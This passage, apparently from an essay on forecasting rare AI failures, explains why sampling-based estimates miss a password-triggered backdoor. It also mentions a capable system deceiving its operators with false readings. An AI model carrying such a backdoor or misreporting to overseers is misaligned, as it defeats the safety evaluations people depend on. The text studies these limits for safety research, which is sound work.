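Most of these methods also work only if there are detectable signs of a failure before it happens. Uesato and colleagues relied on weaker agents that fell in similar places, Pernice and Aranguri on a less safe model that complied more often, and Jones and colleagues on a few queries with unusually high probabilities. A backdoor may give no such sign. Suppose a model misbehaves every time a query contains a certain password, and one time in a billion otherwise. If none of the 900 queries in a sample contained the password, they would all have the same tiny probability of misbehavior. The forecast for 90,000 queries would be just as low, and it would be wrong if any of them contained the password.

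A more capable system may also fail in ways that no earlier version could, such as by showing its operators false readings, and the failures of earlier versions would not help predict these new ones. An estimator that works from the system's weights would not need data on earlier failures, but researchers have so far demonstrated such estimators only for single tokens in small models and for networks with random weights.
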